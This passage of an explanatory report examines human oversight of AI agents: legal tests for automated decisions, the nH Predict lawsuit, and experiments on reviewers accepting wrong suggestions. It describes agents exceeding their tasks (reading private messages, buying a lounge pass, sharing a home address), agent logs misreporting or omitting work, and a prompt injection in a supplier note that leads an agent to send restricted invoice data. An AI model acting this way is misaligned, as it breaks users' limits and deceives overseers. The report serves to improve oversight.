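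An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency narrowed the scope to simplify matters for businesses and to focus on uses without any human involvement, which it considers riskier. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025). Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

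The insurer's employees have the authority that the definition requires. But if they spend their two minutes reading only the agent's summary, they are not reviewing the other relevant information, and their approval doesn't count as human involvement. However, the agency removed insurance from its list of significant decisions, so the regulations probably don't cover this refusal unless it counts as a denial of healthcare services, which are still on the list. The regulations would apply to a similar agent that rejected job or loan applications.

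The EU's AI Act treats certain sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, as high-risk. Article 6(3), as adopted in 2024, exempts a system listed for such a use if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must also do one of four limited jobs: performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has already completed, detecting departures from earlier decisions without replacing a person's assessment, or preparing for an assessment. A system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate them, never qualifies for the exemption.

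Sorting and translating the physiotherapy documents would be preparatory work, but recommending refusal is not, because the recommendation settles 98% of cases. An agent that recommends refusal probably also profiles the patients. The insurer may not need the exemption, though, because the list of high-risk uses covers pricing and risk assessment in health insurance but doesn't mention the payment of private claims. It does cover eligibility for public healthcare benefits, so the same agent would be high-risk if it worked for a public scheme.

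The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar question when software advises doctors. Under a 2016 law, such software can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so don't have to rely primarily on them. In its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support, the FDA treated software as a device if it gave a single specific recommendation. In January 2026, it revised the guidance to say it did not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one recommendation was clinically appropriate and the software met the other conditions.

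The FDA's test doesn't govern the claims agent, which advises on payment rather than treatment, but its central idea is still useful to the insurer. If an employee sees the therapist's notes and the policy term alongside "refuse: recovery complete", they can check the recommendation instead of just deciding whether to trust the agent.

| Test | When a suggestion counts as more than advice | The physiotherapy claim |
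|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | It plays a determining role in a result that significantly affects someone | Strong case that the agent decides |
| California's regulations | The reviewer lacks the knowledge, information or authority to decide | The agent decides if employees read only its summary, but insurance is not on the list |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | It materially influences the outcome, or the system profiles people | More than preparatory, but private claims are probably not on the list |
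| FDA guidance | The professional cannot independently review its basis | Outside the FDA's rules |

So the claim raises doubts under every test, but only Article 22 clearly applies to it. An insurer could comply with the other three sets of rules and still have an agent decide who gets physiotherapy.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

An American court is considering a real case of this kind. In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth Group, the parent of the country's largest health insurer, over a tool called nH Predict. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the public insurance scheme for older people. The lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to cut off payment for rehabilitation after a hospital stay while patients still needed it.

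According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, a post in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, the tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. The lead plaintiff in the lawsuit is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

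UnitedHealth says people made the decisions. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its care support team uses the tool to suggest care and help families plan, while only medical directors decide on coverage. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a similar statement in which Optum, another part of the group, calls the tool "a guide".

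The most relevant allegation is that staff were pressed to agree with the tool. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal documents from naviHealth, the subsidiary that built the tool, set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff had practically no room to differ from the tool. If it applied to an average, they could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's. In either case, the tool could largely determine when payment stopped, even if a medical director signed every refusal.

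Another widely repeated allegation is that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, this figure is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and the complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%.

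The newsletter also cites federal investigators, who found that patients eventually won about 95% of appeals over nursing-home stays, and 97% when naviHealth had processed the request. The high reversal rate therefore doesn't set naviHealth apart from other reviewers, but it suggests that insurers wrongly refuse many of the patients who appeal, whether or not they use this tool.

The court has not yet ruled on who made the decisions. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim held that federal law blocked most of the claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) quotes his description of the central question, which is whether UnitedHealth followed its plan documents. These said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions,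 and the patients argue that UnitedHealth broke that promise. Either side could therefore win whether or not the tool was accurate.

In the same order, from March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it had designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions. She also ordered it to produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care. The company does not have to hand over the tool's source code, data or rules. Elkins did not decide whether UnitedHealth used the tool to make coverage decisions, leaving that question for later in the case.

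Her order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests the tool may have contributed, but other changes in policy or staff incentives could also have raised the rate, which is one reason the patients want the documents.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies the main allegations. The company accepts that it did not cover Lokken's care after the refusal. It also notes that the court has not certified a class, so the case does not yet formally represent other patients. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the patients have until 31 December to ask for certification, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December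 2027. Those dates may change, because on 1 September the court extended one deadline and told both sides to propose changes to the others (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

### Authority to differ, or a record of differing

SCHUFA and UnitedHealth both argue essentially that whoever has the authority to say no is the decider. California's definition is similar but also requires knowledge and a real review. The earlier definition of a human in the loop is also similar, and it counts even a routine endorsement.

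This view is reasonable because a doctor who agrees with an accurate blood test 99 times out of 100 is still practising medicine. If regulators judged reviewers by how often they disagreed, a better agent would make its reviewers look worse, and they might reject a few sound proposals each month to look independent.

The opposing view focuses on the affected person. If an insurer refuses a patient's claim, an employee's authority to pay it doesn't help the patient unless the employee uses it. A company can also easily grant that authority while leaving employees too little time to use it. The SCHUFA ruling reflects this concern, since the judges relied on what banks did with low scores rather than on what the banks were free to do.

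Both views go wrong if they ignore how often the agent is mistaken. The doctor is the one deciding because they would act differently if the patient's symptoms contradicted the test. By the same standard, the insurer's employees are deciding if they would notice when the agent recommended refusing a claim that the insurer should pay, and would pay it. Authority and time make this possible, but only actual cases can show whether it happens.

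### Signs to measure

The easiest sign to measure is the override rate, the share of proposals that reviewers reject or substantially change. For the physiotherapy claims it is 2%. Let e be the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong, s the share of wrong proposals that reviewers overturn, and f the share of correct proposals that they overturn by mistake. Then

override rate = e × s + (1 − e) × f

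Suppose reviewers never overturn a correct proposal, so f is zero. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers catch every error, the override rate is 2%. If the agent is wrong 20% of the time and reviewers catch one error in ten, the override rate is also 2%. Out of 1,000 patients, the insurer wrongly refuses none in the first case and 180 in the second.

An override rate, low or high, therefore doesn't show on its own whether people are deciding. The clerk who opens the top 200 invoices clears about 120 of them as good, an override rate of 60%, but has no influence on the 385 flagged invoices ranked below them. The company should always report the override rate together with the share of cases that a person opened, which here is 34% of the flagged invoices and 2% of all invoices.

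Changes in the override rate are more informative than the rate itself. If it falls from 8% to 2% while the agent and the mix of cases stay the same, reviewers are probably checking less. Comparing reviewers also helps. If the harness assigns cases at random and one employee overrides 9% while another overrides none, they are applying different standards, and at least one of them is making mistakes.

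A short review time can show that a case was not properly reviewed. A claim file of 3,000 words takes about 12 minutes to read, so an employee who spends two minutes on it has read a summary at most. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes an allegation that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, refused claims in batches at a rate of about one a second. Long times are weaker evidence of a proper review, because an employee may leave a file open during lunch. The harness should also record whether the reviewer opened the original documents, and the company should look at the fastest tenth of reviews as well as the average.

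The most informative measure is what reviewers decide when they can't see the suggestion. The insurer could take 400 claims that the agent recommends refusing and randomly split them into two equal groups. Employees would see the recommendation and draft letter as usual for the first group, but only the file, with time to read it, for the second. Suppose they refuse 98% of the claims in the first group and 70% in the second. With 200 claims in each group, the 70% is accurate to within about six percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap.

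In that case, about 280 of the 1,000 patients each month receive a refusal that the same employees would not have given if they had worked unaided and had time to read the file. These refusals may still be correct, since the agent may have detected something the employees missed. A senior assessor should judge a sample from both groups, again without seeing the recommendations. If the assessor mostly agrees with the unaided employees, the normal process is turning the agent's mistakes into refusals.

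If the figures for the two groups had been 98% and 97%, the low override rate would be good news, because the employees would be reaching almost the same conclusions on their own. The insurer should repeat the comparison every few months and after each change of model. If it shows that reviewers change almost nothing even when the agent is wrong, the insurer can give them more time and better information, or stop counting their approval as a safeguard and apply the limits it would set for an agent that acts alone.

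## Making human review catch errors

Suppose 30 of the invoice agent's 1,000 proposals in a month are wrong. A clerk who catches 90% of the wrong ones lets three through, and a clerk who catches 30% lets 21 through. At £500 per error, the losses are £1,500 and £10,500. If neither clerk rejects a sound proposal, their approval rates are 97.3% and 99.1%, so the approval rate, like the override rate, is a poor measure of the errors that get through. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests, which has the same limitation.

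### How often people accept wrong suggestions

In an experiment, researchers can directly measure how many errors reviewers catch, because they know which suggestions are wrong. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers were asked to approve or reject an agent's proposed actions. Each volunteer judged 12 proposals, six of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and ask for approval to send it to the auditor. The agent is allowed to use the email tool and to write to the auditor, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

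Four groups of 20 people saw different amounts of information.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
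| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts, rather than from how they were displayed. Reviewers made fewer unsafe approvals with the linked display than with the plain log, but the difference could be chance, since the 95% interval runs from 20 percentage points fewer to four points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, each display led to seven unsafe approvals out of 30. Half of all the proposals were unsafe, which probably kept the volunteers more alert than a clerk who sees only three bad proposals in 100.

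Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied how people respond when an agent proposes actions nobody asked for. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to review every action approved 40% of these unrequested ones. In a second group, a model approved eight of the necessary actions and sent the other ten to participants, who approved 46% of the unrequested ones. Participants in a third group set rules in advance (allow, ask or never) for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that were sent to them for review.

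Some of these approvals were reasonable. For example, nearly everyone agreed to a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Without that action, the three figures fall to 32%, 40% and 61%. The 67% is also hard to compare with the others because people in that group saw only the actions their own rules had not settled.

People can also check an agent's work and still miss its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests didn't detect. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants left 43 of 71 such faults (61%) unrepaired, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

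Reviewers did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but a targeted check produced evidence that could reveal the fault in only 35, and in five of those they didn't recognise what the evidence showed. In the billing task, rerunning the example revealed nothing, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the fault immediately. Similarly, checking the arithmetic on a forged invoice is unlikely to expose the forgery, because the forger probably added up the figures correctly.

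Training in AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors named the right leading diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

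The trial's summary doesn't give the share of wrong recommendations that doctors accepted, but the two averages allow a rough estimate. If both groups did equally well on unaltered cases, the doctors who received errors got about 62% of the altered cases right, since the average of 90.5% and 61.7% is 76.1%. About 70% of participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation may have been larger.

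Other medical experiments differ widely in how much wrong AI suggestions misled reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. By contrast, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Pathologists lost accuracy by adopting the AI's error in only 12 of those 120.

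The pathologists' AI made its own mistakes, while Dratsch and colleagues decided which of the suggestions shown to radiologists would be wrong. Natural mistakes may be easier or harder to notice than chosen ones. Because the results differ so much, a company can't assume that its own clerks will catch errors at the rate reported in a published experiment.

### What the agent leaves out of its report

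Even an attentive reviewer can judge only what they see, which is often text the agent wrote. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who asked an agent to order food. The participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three items in the shopping cart when there were only two.

Omissions are harder to spot than false statements because the reviewer sees no claim to question. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had participants ask an agent for every tuna appetiser on a recipe website, five of the ten attempts produced a wrong result. In most of those five, the agent had not scrolled down to the examples in the appetiser section.

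Suppose the invoice agent cannot open a delivery note. It compares the invoice with the order and writes "matches the order, recommend payment". The invoice does match the order, but the clerk reads the message as the result of a full check. If the supplier never delivered the goods, the clerk has no reason to suspect it. The harness can prevent this by listing the records the agent opened, those it failed to open and those it never requested. Because the harness carries out the requests, it can produce the list without relying on the agent's account.

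Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records each action, traces which files an agent used to make others, and returns "unknown" when the record is incomplete. In a test with 120 violations, it detected 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. But when the researchers removed some of the records, the share of multi-step violations it detected fell from 86% to 64%. Blocking every "unknown" case then let agents finish only 77% of legitimate tasks.

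An accurate approval request can also be too technical to show the user what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, and in 31 of them the approval request was uninformative. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A request to "update supplier record 4471" is also uninformative if it doesn't mention that the update replaces a bank account number.

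A record of an agent's actions still doesn't cover the choices it made. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' agent assumed that the user lived in Washington state when it looked up museum prices. It didn't assume this for aquarium prices, because the aquarium's website required it to tick a box. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitoring software can find important choices that an agent didn't show its user. The invoice agent, for example, might treat two deliveries as one, and the clerk would need to see that assumption as well as the recommendation.

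### Do experienced users supervise better?

People with more experience using an agent approve fewer of its actions one by one. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users of Claude Code switched off all manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. According to jc-aiwiki, a site of research notes, people with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns (the work the agent does between two user messages), and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as people learning to supervise more efficiently, by watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

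The figures are consistent with that reading, but also with several less favorable ones. Interruptions may be replacing refusals, because someone who approves each step can reject a bad one without interrupting. Experienced users may also set harder tasks. Suppose a new user's agent goes wrong in 10 turns out of 100 and the user interrupts half of those, or 5% of all turns. If an experienced user's harder tasks go wrong in 18 turns out of 100 and that user also interrupts half, the rate rises to 9% with no improvement in supervision. The longest Claude Code sessions grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, so users may well have been giving it harder work.

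Anthropic notes that Claude Code requires manual approval by default, so part of the change may come from people adjusting a setting they never liked. People who gave up on Claude Code after a few bad sessions are also missing from the figures at 750 sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise in interruptions as small.

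Dissanayake and colleagues provide a better test, since they knew where the faults were. Participants who often used AI agents were no better at catching silent faults than those who rarely did, but those more skilled at the task, Python programming, did better. Beginners fixed 17% of the faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though these figures are rough because only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Still, a company choosing a reviewer should probably prefer someone who knows its suppliers well over someone who knows the agent well.

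People can supervise agents better while approving fewer actions if they spend the time they save on the cases that matter. Anthropic's data don't show whether they do, because the company counted interruptions but not the mistakes people missed.

### Planting known errors

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that review can become automatic long before a serious failure gets through. A company can detect this sooner by planting errors. For example, it copies old proposals into a test queue that isn't connected to the bank, introduces errors into 50 of them, and asks the clerk to review the queue as usual. If the clerk catches 35, the measured catch rate is 70%.

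Fifty cases leave a wide margin of uncertainty. A standard way to calculate it is the Wilson interval,

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share caught, n the number of errors planted, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here the interval runs from about 56% to 81%. With 30 wrong proposals a month, the clerk would let through nine at the measured rate, but the true number could be anywhere from about six to 13. If the company planted 200 errors and the clerk caught 140, the interval would narrow to between 63% and 76%.

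A clerk who finds an error in every second proposal will soon start looking harder than usual. To keep the share of errors at 3%, the company would have to mix its 50 altered proposals into a queue of nearly 1,700, which would take about 170 hours to review. Adding ten altered proposals a month to the ordinary queue for five months may be more practical, and would raise the share of errors only from 3% to about 4%. The harness must then intercept any altered proposal the clerk approves before money moves, and someone should test the interception first.

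The result also depends heavily on which errors the company plants. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 75% of the silent faults in the billing task but 8% of those in another task. A clerk might catch nearly every wrong total but hardly any changed bank accounts, so the company should calculate a separate catch rate for each kind of error and plant enough of the expensive ones. It should also count how many correct proposals the clerk rejects, since a clerk who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors.

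Planting errors might keep reviewers alert as well as measure how alert they are, but the evidence for this is weak. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 out of 24 silent faults that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one out of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people did the tasks in that order, so the true effect could be much smaller. If attention fades that quickly, one planted error a week would do little to sustain it.

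The effect of showing people their results may last longer. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. The share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though they had also had more practice by then. Telling clerks promptly which planted errors they missed takes almost no effort, so it's worth doing even on this limited evidence.

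### What helps reviewers

The usual advice is to send reviewers fewer, more serious requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that every request uses some of a reviewer's limited attention, so a system that asks about everything can be less safe than one that asks less often. Too many requests also lead people to stop reviewing altogether. In 80 of the 290 reports of file damage, the user had turned on automatic approval, in some cases because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session.

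But Yan's results suggest that cutting the number of requests is not enough by itself. The people who saw ten requests spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with eight for those who saw all 18, and they caught no more of the unrequested actions. The exercise took only a few minutes, too short to show the effects of fatigue that builds up over weeks. Fewer requests should help more if the clerk uses the extra time to open the original records.

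How many requests a company can safely remove depends on how well its system recognises doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. Deciding which cases are serious is also partly a matter of opinion. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, several people rated the risk of 125 agent actions and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement.

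The timing of checks matters as well as their number. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people finished tasks 13.5% faster when they confirmed the agent's work at intermediate points, and 81% preferred this to confirming only at the end. If the invoice agent has matched a batch of deliveries to the wrong orders, an intermediate check means the clerk can catch the error before the agent drafts thirty queries based on it.

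Putting the original evidence beside the agent's summary has better support, as Hossain and colleagues' results show, but it can also lead reviewers to accept the agent's errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors to answer questions about skin conditions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, the doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, and in 17 of these (35%) the doctor switched to the AI's answer. Doctors switched in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported the AI, but in only two of the 25 where they thought none did.

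A citation that appears to support a wrong suggestion can make it more dangerous. For example, a forged letter confirming a supplier's new bank account would appear to support the agent's recommendation, so the harness should automatically show the account number from the company's own supplier record beside the one on the invoice.

A clearer display can also increase confidence without improving judgement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people a new display that listed the task's requirements, showed which ones the agent had marked as met, and linked each to a screenshot. Accuracy hardly changed (73% with the old display and 77% with the new one). But people's average confidence in the wrong results they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of seven. Green ticks may have contributed, because they also appeared beside requirements the agent had wrongly marked as met.

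There is only weak evidence that asking reviewers to form their own judgement first helps them catch errors. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomised trial with 70 American doctors. Those who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own scored 85%, and those who saw it afterwards scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. Doctors without AI scored 75%. The AI did well on its own, so the trial offered few chances for an independent judgement to prevent harm. In Chanda and colleagues' study, every doctor answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, and many still abandoned a correct answer.

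Everett and colleagues also saw signs that the AI's supposedly independent opinion moved closer to the doctor's when it was given the doctor's answer first. If the company wants two independent opinions on a large invoice, it should hide the clerk's opinion from the agent as well as the agent's from the clerk. Recording the clerk's first answer is useful either way because it shows when the agent changed the clerk's mind.

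Having clerks take turns reviewing is a sensible precaution, though none of these experiments tested it. A clerk who is new to reviewing hasn't grown used to approving the agent's proposals, but may not know, for example, that one supplier always bills in two parts. Since skill at the task mattered so much in the programming study, the company should rotate only among people who know the work.

None of the experiments tested a second human reviewer either, but the arithmetic shows what to expect. If two clerks each catch 70% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both miss an error only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so fewer than three of the 30 wrong proposals get through. Real misses tend to coincide, though, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose each clerk catches 95% of the easier half of the errors and 45% of the harder half, which still averages 70%. Both then miss

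½ × (0.05² + 0.55²) ≈ 15%

of the errors, and four or five get through. That's still about half as many as with one clerk. The second clerk should decide without seeing the first clerk's approval, and the cost of a double review probably limits it to large payments.

Software can also provide a second opinion. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial with 72 doctors, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases and received deliberately wrong recommendations in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The trial doesn't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure, but a similar warning would be easy to add to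 the clerk's screen. The main danger is a green light on a wrong proposal, which might make the clerk less careful.

### Checking outcomes and samples

The company could let the agent act, thoroughly review a random tenth of its actions, and watch for signs of trouble such as complaints from suppliers, instead of spending 100 hours a month reviewing all 1,000 proposals. Anthropic's researchers favour this general approach. Blockchain News reports that they want better monitoring of agents in use and oppose rules requiring human approval of every action, which they expect to add friction without improving safety.

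Sampling is good at revealing a common fault. If 30 of 1,000 actions are wrong, a random 10% sample has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one of them. But sampling does little to stop any particular mistake. A single forged invoice for £50,000 has only a 10% chance of being in the sample, and the money may be gone by the time someone examines it.

Looking at many outcomes together can also reveal faults that are invisible in a single case, most clearly discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI or one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

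Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases and were just as likely to follow it when it was biased. Human oversight therefore didn't prevent the discrimination, even though the professionals rejected nearly half of the advice. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions, but not nationality bias.

A recruiter who reviews a hiring agent's recommendations one at a time can find a plausible reason for almost any of them, and so may miss a bias against women or men. Comparing the results for several hundred similarly qualified men and women can reveal that bias. A company that uses an agent for hiring should make this comparison regularly, however carefully its recruiters review each case.

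Outcome checks also miss some errors. A supplier who is paid twice may not mention it, and an employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. They reveal other errors too late, as when a supplier complains in March that the company paid January's invoice into someone else's account. Sampling and outcome checks can therefore replace approval only where mistakes are small, easy to reverse and likely to be noticed.

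### Green's critique and Article 14

Laws often require human oversight without evidence that it will work. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 40 such policies and argues that people are unable to do the job these policies give them. It also argues that the promise of oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable, so governments adopt algorithms they might otherwise have rejected, and the reviewer may take the blame when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

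The invoice example shows how this can happen without bad faith. Suppose the company will tolerate at most five wrong payments a month, and the agent makes 30 wrong proposals a month. The company would reject the agent if no one reviewed its proposals, but it approves the agent because the manager assumes that the clerk will catch 90% of the errors, leaving three wrong payments. If the clerk actually catches 30%, the company makes 21 wrong payments a month.

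One reply is that human oversight fails often but not always. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's bad advice, and argues that the law should require tests of oversight. The pathology trial also shows that professionals can resist most of an AI's errors. Green also wants evidence before deployment. The two positions differ mainly on whether oversight that passes a test should remain a central safeguard.

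*Better together* defends oversight more broadly, connecting it with accountability, empathy and the prevention of bias. For example, a person can listen to an applicant whose circumstances don't fit the form, which is valuable even if that person is poor at spotting the agent's mistakes. But the person needs time to listen and the power to change the result, and this benefit doesn't justify relying on them to catch errors.

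Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

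The invoice agent would not normally count as high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants would. Under Article 26, the screening agent's deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, so deployers should check which dates now apply.

Article 14 also requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. The doctors in Pakistan had been trained to evaluate AI output and still did worse when that output was wrong, so a training course is weak evidence that oversight is effective. The article doesn't set a minimum catch rate or prescribe a planted-error test. A deployer that runs one anyway can show a regulator a measured catch rate and will know whether its reviewers can do what the law requires.

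## Telling people that an agent is watching and acting

The clerk who reviews the invoice agent's proposals knows that the agent exists, but the purchasing staff whose emails it reads and the supplier whose payment it is holding may not. These people often know things the clerk doesn't, such as why a delivery came in two parts, but they can't correct the agent's mistakes if they have never heard of it.

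### Four groups of people

| Group | Example | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Users who switched the agent on | The clerk and the accounts manager | What it reads, keeps and infers, what it can do alone, and how to stop it |
| Colleagues whose messages it reads | Purchasing staff | Where it is present, who sees its notes, and who can switch it off |
| Outsiders who receive what it writes | A supplier's bookkeeper | Whether a person wrote or approved the message, and how to reach one |
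| Affected people whose case it influences | A self-employed plumber whose payment is on hold | That an agent played a part, on what grounds, and how to challenge the result |

One person can belong to several groups. If the plumber receives a query about the held invoice, he is both an outsider and an affected person. Colleagues need the information before they write something the agent will read, while an affected person needs it when the outcome arrives and there is still time to object.

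### What users agree to

A user usually grants access once, by connecting an app, and the agent relies on that permission for months. The permission covers messages that haven't arrived yet and old ones the user has forgotten. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* gives the example of an old email with an ID, a tax document or a medical record attached. The permission may also cover more products than the user had in mind. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI's dots share plugin permissions with ChatGPT and Codex, so someone who connected Gmail to ChatGPT to find a receipt before dots were released may have given dots access too.

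Two users of Meta's Muse found it easy to misjudge a permission. Matt Robb, who makes videos about technology, asked Muse to sell some items on Facebook Marketplace and then complained that it had given out his home address. Muse had drafted a message template that included the pickup address, and Robb had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time", so Muse sent the address to everyone who made an offer. Jason Aten, a columnist, found that Muse's Mac app had copied his text messages, although he was certain he had refused permission. A Meta executive replied that users have to opt in to message syncing. Aten answered that even if he had clicked something unknowingly, a product shouldn't surprise people like this.

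Two complaints don't show how common such surprises are, but Robb's suggests that permission requests should describe what the agent will actually do. "Send your home address to everyone who makes an offer" is clearer than "send messages to buyers."

It would also suit what users seem to want, since most of the rules that Yan's participants set told the agent to ask first.

Users may know even less about what an agent infers. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop agent that takes repeated screenshots of its user's work. For each batch of screenshots, Coco writes down what the user did, what the user probably wants next, whether to offer help and why. From time to time it combines these notes into broader statements about the user, each linked to the notes behind it. Someone who agreed to screenshots might be surprised to find a lasting entry such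 as "puts off difficult phone calls".

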